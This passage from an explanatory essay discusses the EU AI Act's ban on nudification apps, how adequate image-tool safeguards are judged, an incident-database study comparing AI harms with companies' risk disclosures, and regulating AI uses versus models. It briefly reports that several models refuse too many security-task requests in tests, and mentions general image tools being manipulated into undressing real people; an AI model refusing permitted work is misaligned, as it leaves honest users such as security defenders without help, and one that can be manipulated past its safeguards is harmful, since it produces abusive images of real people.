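|---|---|
| App for undressing people in photographs without their consent | No |
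| General image tool that readily does the same, with weak safeguards | No |
| General image tool with adequate safeguards | Yes |
| App for intimate images that reliably collects proof of consent | Yes |
| Clothes try-on app that exposes no intimate parts | Yes |

These two conditions fit the idea of a separable hazard well. A general image tool can block requests to undress real people and still do nearly everything its customers want, but the same block would remove a nudification app's entire function.

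Judging the safeguards is harder. The recitals suggest cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and images, and responding to reports of abuse. They call safeguards adequate if they match the state of the art and prevent such material or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. Suppose a tool receives 10 million requests a day, one in a thousand seeks a forbidden image, and the safeguards stop 99% of those:

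10,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 100 forbidden images a day

The law sets no numerical threshold for deciding whether that is good enough. It also does not define a "significant" technical change, which matters for open-weight image models that people can retrain at home. The Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027.

Consent raises the same difficulty as permission in security testing, because one of two identical images can be legal and the other illegal, depending on whether the person shown consented. A general tool can avoid the question by refusing to produce any such images of real people, and most users would lose little.

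Users can also break the ban, but only if they are deployers and use a system for this purpose. Someone who uses AI privately is not a deployer under the Act. A teenager who uses AI at home to undress a classmate in a photograph would therefore be subject to other laws, such as criminal law, and not to the ban.

*EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026) reported on 3 December, one day after the ban took effect, that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU. That is too soon to judge the ban, but the fines may not deter small operators. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) points out that fines for small and medium-sized companies are capped at a fixed sum or a percentage of turnover, whichever is lower. A site with a turnover of €1 million would risk at most €70,000.

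Pressuring the companies that help people find nudification apps may work better. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* describes requests for information that the Commission sent to Apple's and Google's app stores, Google Search and Meta under a separate law on online services. Fortra similarly targeted the internet providers that hosted cracked copies of Cobalt Strike.

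### What 1,901 incidents can tell us

Evidence that most harm comes from AI used for its intended purpose would support the Act's basic approach. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) provides relevant data on 9,001 AI incidents since 2016, drawn from three public databases, and compares 1,901 of them with the risks that US-listed companies had disclosed to investors.

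A Claude model labeled each incident using its records and the news articles they linked to, and supported every label with a quotation. One label recorded whether the harm fell within the system's purpose. It did if someone was using the system for what it was evidently for, even if an error or bias caused the harm. Harm counted as misuse if someone turned a working system to a use its provider did not intend, and all other cases were labeled "unclear". Harm from a nudification app used to undress a stranger would count as within the app's purpose, while the same harm from a general image tool that someone had manipulated into doing this would count as misuse.

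The paper does not report what share of incidents fell into each class. Its nearest figure is for the risk category "malicious actors and misuse", which made up 43% of all 9,001 incidents but only 8% of the 1,901. The smaller set included only incidents that the team could link to a listed company with suitable filings, and for 1,706 of the 3,828 malicious incidents, no organization was named as providing or deploying the AI. Malicious use therefore looks like a minor problem in the smaller set. The category is also an imperfect substitute for the purpose label, because it includes intimate deepfakes from apps built to make them.

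Even if the shares were published, they would need careful interpretation. The labels agreed well overall with a human coder's on 100 incidents, but the paper reports no separate agreement score for purpose. The coders also did not judge whether misuse was reasonably foreseeable, which is the standard in the Act. The databases depend on news coverage, so they overrepresent incidents involving large companies and English-speaking countries, and they do not record how often people use AI without harm. They can show that both kinds of harm occur, but not which is more common or how risky a particular use is.

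The study's main result is more solid. Companies' filings covered the relevant type of risk for 67% of incidents in which a system failed or came under attack, but for only 2% of harms to society such as disinformation. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that failures cost a company money, while harm to the public rarely gives anyone a legal claim against the company. If a propaganda tool writes persuasively, its maker may never see a failure.

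### Regulating uses or regulating models

People who want to regulate uses of AI argue that a model by itself does no harm. In 2024, the computer scientist Andrew Ng compared AI to an electric motor, which can go into a blender or a guided bomb, and argued for regulating the blender instead of the motor. Regulators can set a sensible standard for a hiring tool because they know whom it affects. Regulating uses can also avoid burdening researchers who release a model that others might misuse.

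This works when the person responsible for the use is willing to obey the law. An employer can be found, has a reputation to protect, and can keep records of its decisions. A criminal who writes ransomware is already breaking the law and will not comply with these rules either. The model's maker may then be the only law-abiding party able to intervene, and it largely loses that chance once it publishes the weights. There are also far fewer companies training the most capable models than people using them.

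Some of the burden of regulating models falls on honest users. If a regulator fines a company for every attack its model assists but never for refusing to help a defender, the company will make its model refuse too many requests, as several models already do in tests on security tasks. Strict rules in Europe might also lead some customers to switch to open-weight models from elsewhere.

The Act regulates both, which is the better choice because neither approach covers the other's hardest cases. Its rule for general image tools goes further by requiring makers to prevent one specific result. That rule suits images because a filter can usually detect a realistic nude of a real person, and few customers need one. Extending the rule to attack code would be a mistake while filters cannot distinguish a security tester's exploit from a criminal's.
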